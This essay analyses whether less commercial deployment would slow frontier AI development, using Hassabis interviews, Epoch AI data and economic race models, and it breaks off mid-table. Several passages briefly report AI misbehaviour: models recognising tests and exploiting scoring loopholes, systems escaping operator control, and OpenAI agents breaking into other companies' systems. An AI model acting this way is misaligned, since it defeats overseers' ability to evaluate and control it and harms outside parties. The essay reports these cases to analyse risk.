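# Would less commercial deployment slow the AI race? Commercial incentives and the case for academic or international AI projects

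## What is the argument for taking commerce out of frontier AI?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and are known as frontier developers. They earn their money through commercial deployment, which means selling or offering a model to outside users as a product or service. Many people inside and outside these companies think the work is moving too fast to be safe, and some of them blame the competition to sell. They argue that without the commercial reward, development would slow down and pass to universities or to an international project modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of mostly European states funds and governs.

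Demis Hassabis has made much of this case from inside the industry. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and now runs it as part of Google, which bought it in 2014. In 2025 he told the *Guardian* that, given the choice, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and done more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The journalist Cleo Abram read this remark back to him in an April 2026 interview, which Versolexis transcribed. He replied that he would have liked the best scientists to work together on the last stages of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the brain. They would have done this in "a kind of CERN-like effort", understanding each step as they took it. That might have taken one or even two decades longer, which he thought sensible for such a consequential technology. In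 a conversation at Stanford's business school that McDowell (2026) published in June, he put the delay at perhaps ten years. He expects AGI around 2030 on the present course, so the slower route would have reached it between about 2040 and 2050.

In Hassabis's plan, developers would have used those extra years to split off specialised systems and apply them to diseases, materials and energy. His model for this is AlphaFold. DeepMind published its predicted structures for about 200 million proteins for free, and he says three million researchers use them. He wanted to shield the general system from the market, but his plan still has a place for commerce. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he runs alongside DeepMind, is meant to earn money from treatments for richer countries and spend some of it on diseases the industry neglects.

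### What a frontier developer does with its computers

Training and running large models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to power them. Together these are usually called compute, and a developer uses it in several ways. Its researchers try out new designs and train new models in order to make models more capable, which is called capability research. Other staff do safety research, for instance by testing whether a model will help with an attack or deceive its operators. Serving customers also takes compute, because the developer has to run the trained model to answer each question, a process called inference. The developer's own employees also use its models, often to write the code for the next one. This is called internal deployment, and it can grow even if the company sells nothing.

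In the short run, selling AI can slow research because serving customers and training new models require the same machines. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, quotes Hassabis on the need to "balance serving with training" now that the systems are fully commercial, while memory chips are scarce. Over a longer period, sales may speed research up, since customers' payments buy more chips. Nobody can tell from reasoning alone which effect is larger.

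Slower deployment and slower capability research are different things. "Left in the lab for longer" sounds like a remark about deployment, but delaying AGI by ten years would require slower research. A developer could keep its best model from the public and train the next one at full speed, leaving outsiders with less view of what was coming. Hassabis told Abram that the public now uses models perhaps three to six months behind those in the labs. A rule that only delayed release would widen that gap and might not slow research at the frontier. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis called for an American standards body to which developers would submit models up to 30 days before release. He treated a coordinated slowdown in development as a separate, stronger measure, for use if the situation became serious enough.

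### Why a race might raise the risk

Racing dynamics arise when competition makes each developer move faster, or more carelessly, than it otherwise would. Hassabis described the situation at Stanford as a prisoners' dilemma, which a small example with invented scores can illustrate. Two developers each choose a careful schedule or a fast one. If both are careful, each scores 3. If both are fast, neither gains ground and both run more risk, so each scores 2. If only one is fast, it scores 4 and the careful one scores 1. Going fast is the better choice whatever the rival does, because it scores 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival and 2 instead of 1 against a fast one. Both therefore go fast and score 2, although each would score 3 under an agreement that both could trust.

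An AI developer may take too much risk because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on others. Suppose that skipping a round of tests is worth 10 to a developer and adds a one-in-a-hundred chance of a disaster that would do 10,000 in harm to the world. The expected harm is 100. If a twentieth of that would fall on the developer, it expects to lose 5 and gain 10, so it skips the tests. Economists call the harm that falls on others an externality. Here it is a hazard externality, because the developer passes on a risk. A rival makes the problem worse, since the developer would also lose its lead while it ran the tests. But the developer has reason to skip them even without a rival or customers, because the gain of 10 could be scientific fame or a military advantage instead of revenue. Much of the dispute about commerce is over how far those other rewards would replace money as a motive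 if the money were removed.

Hassabis named two dangers to Abram: people or states who turn AI to harmful ends, and AI systems that escape their operators' control as they become more capable and act more on their own. In July 2026, employees of several rival AI companies signed a joint statement that, as Fortune (2026) reported, singled out systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. A race could make any of these dangers more likely because developers have less time for testing, and one that sees a warning sign has a strong reason to carry on when a competitor is close behind. Knowledge of how the models work also falls behind what they can do, which Hassabis says is already happening. None of this quantifies the risk, and he acknowledges that experts disagree about it.

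### The four steps, and what would refute them

Set out in full, the argument for removing commerce has four steps:

1. Commercial reward is a main cause of the speed of frontier development.
2. Less commercial deployment would remove that cause.
3. Leadership would then pass to academic or international projects.
4. Those projects would be slower and more careful.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so moderate doubts add up. A reader who thinks each step has a 70% chance of being true if the earlier ones are true should give the whole argument about a 24% chance.

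Hassabis's account is good but limited evidence about why AI is advancing so fast. He told his Stanford audience that chatbots changed the field. Researchers had expected language to need several more breakthroughs, then found that a known design, the transformer, could handle it with enough engineering and money. From then on, developers could spend money to make models more capable, and customers would pay for the improvement. He calls the result probably the most ferocious competition the technology industry has seen. But he also describes a race between the United States and China, and he does not say how much of the speed comes from each rivalry. He also does not think commercial pressure only speeds things up. He told Albergotti that it stops companies from sharing research as openly as they once did, and Albergotti infers that commercial success may delay whatever comes after today's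 models. Staff at leading developers had generally told Albergotti that secrecy makes no difference, because people change employers so often. The claim that commerce is a main cause of the speed would fail if the field had advanced as quickly before there was much to sell, or if scientists and governments with no profit motive raced just as hard.

Whether less deployment would remove the cause of the race depends on which reward developers are chasing. One is today's sales, and another is the commercial prize, the lasting profit and market position that investors expect the leader to gain. A company can pursue that prize for years on investors' money without selling anything. DeepMind started in much this way, with a couple of million dollars, founders who took no salary and a plan to build AGI. Hassabis says he would have found a way to do the work in a university if he had had to, which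 suggests that profit did not draw him to it, though it may well explain the scale on which he now does it. This step of the argument would fail if developers that withheld their products kept training new models at the old pace, or if their customers moved to a rival and paid for its research instead.

The third claim is that a university consortium or a body of states would take the place of a leading company that stepped back. Another company, in the same country or abroad, or a defence ministry could equally take it. Academic alternatives exist. In January 2026 Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, announced an agreement with two Swiss universities, ETH Zürich and EPFL, to collaborate on open models. James Landay of the institute described the purpose as a shared capability that no single company or country controls, which is a different aim from overtaking the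 frontier developers. The claim would fail for universities if they could not obtain the chips and staff for frontier training even with generous public funding. It would fail for international projects if states would not pay for one, or if they founded one and the companies stayed ahead of it.

People often take the last step of the argument for granted, perhaps because academic science has a reputation for patience. But Stanford HAI's own staff recommend open models partly because they expect them to accelerate innovation. A publicly funded laboratory can also have deadlines, rivals and a government that wants results. If such laboratories had a record of hurrying or cutting corners under pressure, the argument that they would handle AI more carefully would be weak. The extra time also has to be useful for safety research. If safety researchers learn mainly by studying the most capable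 models, they might learn less from ten years of slower progress than the length of time suggests.

### Three proposals that people confuse

A call for less commerce in AI can mean that one developer sells less, that all developers sell less, or that law or public ownership removes the profit motive. The strength of each of the four steps depends on which of these is meant.

Hassabis has little faith in unilateral restraint, where one company holds back while its rivals remain free to choose. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if every other major company joined. He said he thought so, but added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use" without worldwide agreement on at least some minimum standards. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from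 Robert Wright's newsletter. Wright fairly remarked that it is easy to support a joint pause when nobody expects the others to join. The head of a competing company also has an interest in believing that stopping alone is pointless. Hassabis could still be right, but how rivals have behaved when one developer held back is better evidence than his opinion.

A common rule binds every developer at once, so no developer has to fear being overtaken by others the rule covers. Such a rule could limit sales or research, and the proposals of 2026 mostly concern research. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, AI leaders at Davos said it would probably be better for everyone if they slowed down. The employees' statement of July asked Washington to support international work on tools for pacing development, but did not ask any company to slow down for now.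 Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* mentions "Plan A", a plan by some influential researchers for international collaboration and a coordinated delay. Under a limit on research, companies could keep selling existing models. A common limit on sales alone would cut revenue but leave each developer free to prepare for the end of the limit, when the commercial rewards would still be available.

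To remove the profit motive entirely, a government would have to nationalise the developers, ban for-profit companies from training frontier models, or make a CERN-like project the only lawful place to build them. Developers would then no longer compete for profit, though prestige and national security would still motivate them. Founding a public project while the companies carry on, known as public entry, is a much weaker measure because it adds another competitor without changing the others' motives. Hassabis's magic-wand version, in which the best minds gather in one facility, assumes that no serious competitor remains outside it.

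### The main objections

Critics object to almost every part of the argument. They argue that governments would still race for military and economic power even if no company could make money from AI. A careful developer that leaves the market would lose customers, and influence over the field, to a less careful one. Chips that no longer serve customers can train new models, so selling less might speed up research. Universities lack the money and compute to lead. An international project needs trust between states, which Hassabis himself concedes is hard to find at present. A single project might also concentrate power over AI in very few hands. Chips would keep improving during a pause, so AI progress could jump suddenly once it ended.

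Other objections concern what the public would lose. Hassabis told Abram that in-house testing, however extensive, misses faults that millions of users find, and that people adjust better to AI in small steps than to AGI all at once. A delay of ten or twenty years would also postpone any cures and other benefits that require a general system rather than specialised programs like AlphaFold.

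## Has commercial competition made AI development faster and less careful?

The claim that commercial reward drives frontier AI rests heavily on one episode. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a month Google was treating it as a threat to its main business. What followed is good evidence that competition affects when companies release their models, but much weaker evidence that it affects how soon they can build them.

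### How ChatGPT changed Google

OpenAI's rivals already had language models of similar quality when ChatGPT appeared. The Capabilities Index, published by the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many tests into one score. GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT, dates from March 2022 and scores about 119. Google's PaLM, from April 2022, scores about 115, and DeepMind's Chinchilla, from March 2022, about 111. Scores for models this old are so uncertain that PaLM may have been as good as GPT-3.5. Neither Google nor DeepMind released its model.

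Google also had a chatbot that could compete with ChatGPT, but according to Android Authority's *Google might be hitting the panic button to protect Search from ChatGPT*, it might reduce the company's advertising income. Google earns money when people click on the advertisements beside its search results, and a chatbot that answers the question gives them less reason to click. Commercial incentives therefore probably caused a delay at first, because companies with a profitable product to protect had a reason to keep the new technology in the lab, although those without one had a reason to release it.

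Google responded to ChatGPT within weeks. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (22 December 2022) describes a massive effort to catch up, although Google's executives were still publicly cautious about new AI features. The New York Times had reported that management had declared a "code red". 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, moved teams from other work to develop and release AI products. The company also asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help, according to Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*. Pichai later said he had not used the phrase "code red" himself, but did not deny that someone had. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. By April, Fortune (2023)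 was discussing reports that Samsung might replace Google with Microsoft's Bing as the default search engine on its phones, which put a contract worth $3 billion a year at risk.

In the same year Google merged its two AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, and put Hassabis in charge. He explained in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) that frontier training had come to need so much compute that even Google could not supply two projects, so it pooled its researchers and chips in one, called Gemini. He also said he was proud of "getting the shipping culture going", by which he meant taking calculated risks and releasing products fast. Albergotti notes that DeepMind had worked for years without pressure to add to Google's profits. It now supplies the models for Search, YouTube and Chrome. The shortage of compute might have forced a merger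 even if ChatGPT had never appeared, but the new emphasis on fast releases is harder to explain without a competitor.

None of this quickly gave Google a better model. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no other model beat it on the index until an Anthropic model did 352 days later.

Three years after ChatGPT's release, Google and OpenAI swapped places. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and about two weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared his own code red. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion and needed more subscription revenue to satisfy its investors. In his memo, Altman promised a new model the following week that already beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. OpenAI was under clear commercial pressure, but it had evidently built the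 model before Altman wrote the memo, so the code red can at most have brought the release forward. Any effect on research would appear only in later models.

### How often the lead changes hands

If companies of similar strength are racing, the lead should change often. Between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026, 17 models took first place on the Capabilities Index. Epoch AI puts the median stay there at about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 stayed the longest of any model since GPT-4, at 98 days.

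These figures make the contest look closer than it was, because Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader. Claude 3 Opus, for example, scores 126.6 and GPT-4 scores 125.8, but the margin of error on each is several points. Epoch also revises old scores as it adds tests. In an edition with data to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro is about two points ahead of GPT-5.2, so by those scores OpenAI had not regained the lead after Altman's code red. In the mid-2026 edition, GPT-5.2 is ahead by a third of a point.

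Sometimes the leading model lost its place to another model from the same company. Epoch lists the six longest stays at the top, and its dates show that three ended this way, when OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini, GPT-5 replaced o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5. OpenAI may have hurried these releases because rivals were close behind, but we can't tell from the number of times the lead changed.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two readings of the same chart. GPT-4 may have been an outlier that rivals needed a long time to match, or competition may have become fiercer, with smaller steps at shorter intervals. Both could be true. But more frequent releases need not mean faster progress. A company that improves its models by ten points in a year can release one large improvement or five small ones. Competition gives it a good reason to release five, because customers may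 switch to a better model rather than wait for the large improvement. The frequency of releases is therefore a poor measure of how fast the underlying research is moving, though it is a fair measure of commercial pressure.

### Testing before release

Faster releases would matter less if developers still tested each model as thoroughly as before. In the best-known report that testing has been cut, the *Financial Times* said in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week to check OpenAI's o3 model for dangers, while testers of GPT-4 had six months. People who had worked on the tests told the newspaper that the cause was pressure to release quickly. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That could explain part of the difference, though automation helps least with dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for. The report covers one company, and there is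 no consistent public record of testing times across the industry to show how typical it was.

The number of days spent on testing is also an incomplete measure of care. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often recognise that they are being tested, and they exploit loopholes in the scoring. A week of testing may therefore reveal less than it did in 2023, even if the testers are equally diligent. To stay as sure of its models as before, a developer would have to test them for longer, but it has a strong reason not to if a rival is seven weeks behind.

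The same report also contains evidence that companies have become more careful. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which explain how they will manage the risks of more capable models. Several also added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice make biological weapons. Companies have built up safety procedures that hardly existed in 2022, so competition has not simply driven out caution. But the systems they must check have also become more capable and harder to examine. Most of the procedures are voluntary, and this evidence does not show whether they have kept pace with the danger.

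In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have in place as its models become more capable. It had earlier pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, which is the behaviour the prisoners' dilemma predicts. The change shows how much a voluntary promise can depend on competitors. It is better evidence than an anonymous complaint about deadlines, because a developer with a reputation for caution put the condition in its own policy.

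The change does not prove that Anthropic skipped any particular test or that it made the change for money. A company that thought its rivals were reckless might refuse to fall behind them even if it expected to earn nothing, and a well-funded state laboratory could put it under the same pressure as a commercial competitor.

Staff across the industry describe a similar problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed the July 2026 statement on pacing development. Signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta accepted that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". They know their employers' plans better than outsiders do, but like Hassabis they have an interest in believing this. The claim also has an exception, since OpenAI paused some of its own training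 that summer after its agents broke into other companies' systems.

The signatories are not all referring to commercial competition either. One of them, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project, the non-commercial American programme to build the atomic bomb, and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

### Did AI advance faster after November 2022?

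If ChatGPT set off a commercial race that sped up research, the effect should show in the resources that go into models or in what the models can do. Training computation is the easiest of these to track over a long period.

In early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. A later Epoch study tested whether the newest models used more computation than that rate would predict. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in May 2020, with about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Fourfold annual growth from there gives 1 × 10²⁵ operations by March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared, and 4 × 10²⁵ by December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 actually used 2 × 10²⁵ operations and Gemini Ultra 5 × 10²⁵.

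Gemini Ultra is a more informative case than GPT-4, which came out less than four months after ChatGPT, too soon for its size to be a response. Google merged two research groups to build Gemini Ultra and released it a year after its code red, but the model's size was still close to the earlier trend. Epoch looked for a jump in the size of Google's largest models and found no decisive evidence of one.

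Nobody seems to have found a sharp change in the growth of training compute at the end of 2022, but the data cannot exclude a moderate acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that compute grew 4.4 times a year from February 2022 to May 2024, but with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.8. Its *Trends in AI* gives fivefold growth a year for frontier language models since 2020, a period that begins well before ChatGPT.

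This counts against the simplest version of the argument, that commercial competition suddenly sped up a slow academic field. But what sustains the trend may have changed, because each year of fourfold or fivefold growth costs far more than the last. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, if the largest run costs $50 million one year, the largest run five years later costs about $4 billion. A wealthy company can spend $50 million out of curiosity, but to spend $4 billion, and more than twice that the following year, it needs investors who expect a return.

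Without ChatGPT and the revenue that followed, the trend might therefore have flattened, because developers might have kept to it for a year or two and then run out of money. Nobody can observe that alternative history, so the size of the effect is a matter of judgement, but it is hard to name another source that would have supplied tens of billions of dollars at such short notice. Axios calls the construction of AI data centres the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on the story of AI's success.

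Chip purchases did surge after ChatGPT. According to Epoch AI, the computing power the industry added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Companies use these chips to serve customers as well as to train models, so not all of the added computing power went to research. But companies had far more hardware by 2024 than two years earlier, and they could use some of it for experiments.

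Capabilities also began to improve faster, but not immediately after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the best score on its index between December 2021 and December 2025, and in the best fit the slope changes in April 2024. The top score rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 afterwards. The date is uncertain, with a 90% range from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be anything from 1.3-fold to threefold. Even the earliest date in that range is more than three months after ChatGPT's release.

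Most of the slower period thus came after the commercial race had begun. The best estimate is that the index kept rising at the old rate for 16 months after ChatGPT's release, even though Google was on an emergency footing and investors were putting large sums into the industry. One explanation is that companies had to raise money, buy and install chips, and run experiments before competition could speed up progress, and 16 months is a plausible time for that.

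Epoch points to technical advances as another cause of the acceleration. Such advances can speed up a field whether or not a company makes them. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. In Epoch's later figures, the frontier advances by 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

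The two explanations overlap, because a company with more chips can try more ideas and exploit a good one sooner. But they predict different outcomes without commercial development. If money mattered most, progress would have stayed near the old rate or fallen below it, whereas if the method mattered most, a smaller, non-commercial field might have found it a little later and then accelerated too. We can't tell which is right from the index alone, because it shows only one change of slope and several possible causes occurred close together. I would put more weight on the spending data than on the date of that change.

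### Other reasons to hurry

DeepMind and OpenAI both set out to build AGI years before either had much to sell. When Demis Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he turned down a higher offer from Facebook because he thought he could reach AGI sooner with Google's computers. "What mattered to me was not the money, it was the mission," he told Fortune. According to the same magazine, the sale so alarmed Elon Musk that he and Sam Altman founded OpenAI as a rival. On that account, their rivalry began with the fear that one company would control a technology that would decide the future. Training compute was already growing about fourfold a year.

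This history is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks the race is about sales. But it also shows why researchers with no great interest in profit ended up inside profitable companies. Scientific ambition and the belief that AGI will be decisive can explain why people want to go fast, but those people still need money to do it. If the commercial reward vanished, they would still want to hurry but would have far less to spend unless a government stepped in.

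The rivalry between the United States and China gives governments their own reason to step in. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) traces the rivalry's effect on American policy. Soon after taking office in 2025, President Trump cancelled his predecessor's safety reporting requirements for AI companies, and the White House followed with a plan called "Winning the Race" that promised to remove barriers to innovation. Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, think the idea of a race is mistaken as well as dangerous. They argue that there is no finish line, and that techniques leak so quickly that a country which speeds up also speeds up its rival. In their view, the idea gives companies a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. They expect that without it, ordinary competition would continue but developers would take more time to test.

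That last claim is hard to reconcile with the events of 2022 and 2023, when Google changed course because of a company in San Francisco. It is also hard to reconcile with the gaps between competitors. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. The lead among American models has changed about every seven weeks. An American developer that spends an extra month on testing is therefore more likely to be overtaken by another American developer than by a Chinese one.

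Competition with China seems to matter more as a reason not to regulate than as a direct cause of fast development. Politicians who believe any delay helps Beijing are less likely to impose the common rule that would let American companies slow down together. Rivalry between states may therefore prolong the commercial race, though it did not start it. It could also become the main reason development is fast if governments began to fund frontier development themselves.

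Cheaper chips account for part of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023. If developers had spent the same amount each year and changed nothing else, their training compute would have grown about 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. The rest comes mainly from larger budgets, and Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion for the whole period since 2010. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, larger numbers of chips in training clusters have probably been the biggest single factor since 2018, with longer training and better hardware also contributing. Performance per dollar was almost flat until the middle of 2024, so cheaper hardware cannot explain the rush that followed ChatGPT. Progress in hardware also partly depends on commerce, because chip makers design better products for customers willing to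 buy them in enormous numbers.

These causes suggest that commerce has mattered more as a source of money than as a motive. A policy that made the work less commercial but left developers' budgets intact, for example by discouraging advertising or consumer products, would therefore probably do little to slow development. Cutting off investment would slow it, provided that no state replaced the money.

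### How commerce can slow research and reward care

Competition also makes companies keep secrets. Google published the design of the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. That gives companies good reason to keep their next discoveries to themselves, and Hassabis regrets this loss of openness. He told Albergotti about a time when only a few dozen people worked seriously on AI and most of them were good friends. If that group shared ideas freely and companies now withhold them, several teams must repeat work that one of them could have shared. A return to universities could then speed up the exchange of ideas, though it would also reduce the money available to pursue them.

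How much secrecy slows the field depends on how well companies keep secrets, and their record is poor. OpenAI revealed little about the methods behind o1 when it released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek had mastered the same approach and released R1. Arbel and Tokson argue that releasing o1 gave away the most valuable fact, that the approach worked, so rivals could concentrate on a target they knew they could reach.

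Selling access to a model also lets competitors copy some of its abilities. They can collect the model's answers and train their own systems on them, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies did this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Commercial pressure discourages companies from publishing their research, but it also gives rivals access to the resulting models. For companies close behind the leader, that access probably makes up for much of the lost publication. Academic researchers lose more from the secrecy because they cannot afford to reproduce a frontier model from partial information.

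Customers can also make developers more careful. A company that buys an AI system to handle its accounts wants correct sums, and will leave a supplier whose product keeps failing. Arbel and Tokson list reliability, cost and speed among the qualities that users weigh against intelligence. A developer who wants to keep such customers has to do a lot of testing that a laboratory interested only in discovery might find tedious.

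This kind of care is limited because market pressure is weaker when the people harmed are not customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes product accidents, which hurt the customer, from non-product accidents, which hurt somebody else. Customers can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere, so market pressure works alongside the law to make the seller careful. But if a model helps a criminal attack a hospital, the patients are not the developer's customers and cannot put pressure on it by taking their business elsewhere. The damage may also exceed everything the company owns, in which case even a successful lawsuit would recover only part of it.

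Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, proposes compulsory insurance as the remedy, so he has a financial interest in the diagnosis. But the distinction holds even if one rejects the remedy, and it helps explain why the evidence on care looks so mixed. Competition gives developers strong reasons to fix faults that customers notice and much weaker reasons to spend a month looking for a rare danger to strangers, especially when they could lose the lead in that month.

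## What do economic models say a commercial prize does to a race?

Economists can use models to study how fast AI would advance without a prize to win, which the record since 2022 cannot show. They specify what each developer gains and loses by going faster, work out what it would choose given its rivals' choices, then remove the prize and solve the model again. The results depend heavily on where they assume the danger comes from and on what developers in the model can see and do.

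Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, published as a report by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2013 and as a journal article in 2016. In its model, several teams race to build the first AI, which they expect to transform the world, and each can improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety. The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. Extra teams and greater enmity between them can both make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that the danger also rises as the teams learn more about each other. One possible explanation is that a team that knows a rival is close behind has a definite reason to cut corners, while a team that doesn't know its rivals' progress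 may not.

The prize in this model is being first with a powerful technology, and the teams could be armies or companies, so nothing in the model is specifically commercial.

### Why firms may race towards a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces the teams with firms that have limited resources. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays arrival. If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts more of them to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

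They also find that a firm that reaches AGI can expect to profit only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the risk is so high that the firm should expect to lose, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains, in a piece published by the school where two of the three authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

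To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AGI is worth 20 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, while every firm loses 100 in a disaster. With few firms, the chance of disaster is 10%, so the winner expects to gain 18 from the prize and lose 10 from the risk, for a net gain of 8. With many firms, the chance is 25%, so the winner expects to gain 15 and lose 25, for a net loss of 10. Every firm would then prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that loses the race expects to lose 25, because it bears the same risk without the prize, so each firm is still 15 better off winning.

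A bigger disaster doesn't change this. If the disaster cost every firm 1,000, the winner would expect to lose 235 and the others 250, so winning would still be 15 better than losing, because the shared loss cancels out. Tan's *The Suicide Region* applies similar reasoning to the United States and China, which are both investing faster although they acknowledge that AGI could fail catastrophically. In a later version, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Tan finds conditions under which firms invest and deploy as fast as possible despite expecting to lose money, no matter how large the catastrophe is.

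Private liability works differently because it falls on one firm, and Tan finds that it can deter unsafe deployment if the rules are well designed. In the example, a builder that had to pay a further 80 after a disaster would expect to lose another 20, so it would rather let somebody else win. Nobody could collect such a payment after a disaster that killed everyone, but Tan argues that a developer cannot know in advance how bad a failure would be, so the threat of paying for lesser disasters also discourages the behaviour that causes the worst ones.

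The cancellation depends on the assumption that the chance of disaster is the same whichever firm wins. A firm whose own haste makes disaster more likely has a reason to slow down, and that reason grows with the size of the disaster.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also warn that if a small group of developers lost its commercial income, it might reach AGI later but less safely. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of the money on safety. The researchers see more promise in mergers, binding commitments and, in some circumstances, a cautious public project than in cutting revenue.

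### What a month of delay is worth to a racing lab

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the race's speed comes from the prize. He models the final stretch of development, from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each put 5% of their compute into safety, choose a share, x, for capability research, and use the rest to serve customers. When x is 50%, the stretch takes 18 months.

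The arrival time T for any other research share follows from one formula:

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

Here x₀ is the reference research share of 50%, and T₀ is the 18 months a lab takes at that share. The exponent ε is one half, so a lab needs four times the research compute to double its pace. The growth rate γ reflects Gan's assumption that compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity once a year. That makes e^(γT) equal to 2^(T/12), or about 2.83 after 18 months. If a lab halves its research share to 25%, the right-hand side becomes 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or about 3.59, and T comes to 22.1 months. Halving the share delays the lab by only about four months because it does its later work with more chips.

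In the model, danger comes from having a capable AI system in use, which adds some hazard every month, and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both. A year of it at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%, so a slower lab reaches each stage with more safety research done, but it also spends longer there. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe.

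The central quantity is V, the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. At the racing speed, V is 0.083. V falls as the labs slow down, so each further month of delay reduces the hazard by less.

Whether the labs accept another month of delay depends on who decides. Suppose first that a common rule sets the same research share for all three labs to maximise their joint value. One of them will win the prize whatever the speed, so delay only postpones the reward. The rule adds another month as long as V is at least the monthly discount rate r, which Gan sets at 0.25%.

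A lab deciding for itself sees less benefit and more cost. If there are N labs and only one slows down, the total hazard falls by V/N. The lab gives up r by waiting, and some of its chance of the prize as well. Two symbols describe that second loss:

- κ measures how much a head start helps. Each month ahead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan uses 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5, and a lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third.
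- π is the prize's share of everything the industry would be worth at the end. Each surviving lab is worth B whether or not it wins, the winner gets a further Π, and π = Π/(Π + NB). Gan sets it at 0.5, which makes the prize worth three times B.

When the labs are level, a month's delay costs each of them κ(N−1)π/N in lost chances of the prize. It accepts the month only if V/N is at least r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying through by N gives the hurdle:

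V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

With three labs, the first part is 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%, and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. Together they come to about 8.3% a month, 33 times the 0.25% hurdle under a common rule. If the prize did not depend on speed, κ would be zero and only the 0.75% would remain.

| Situation | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute for research | Months to arrival | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
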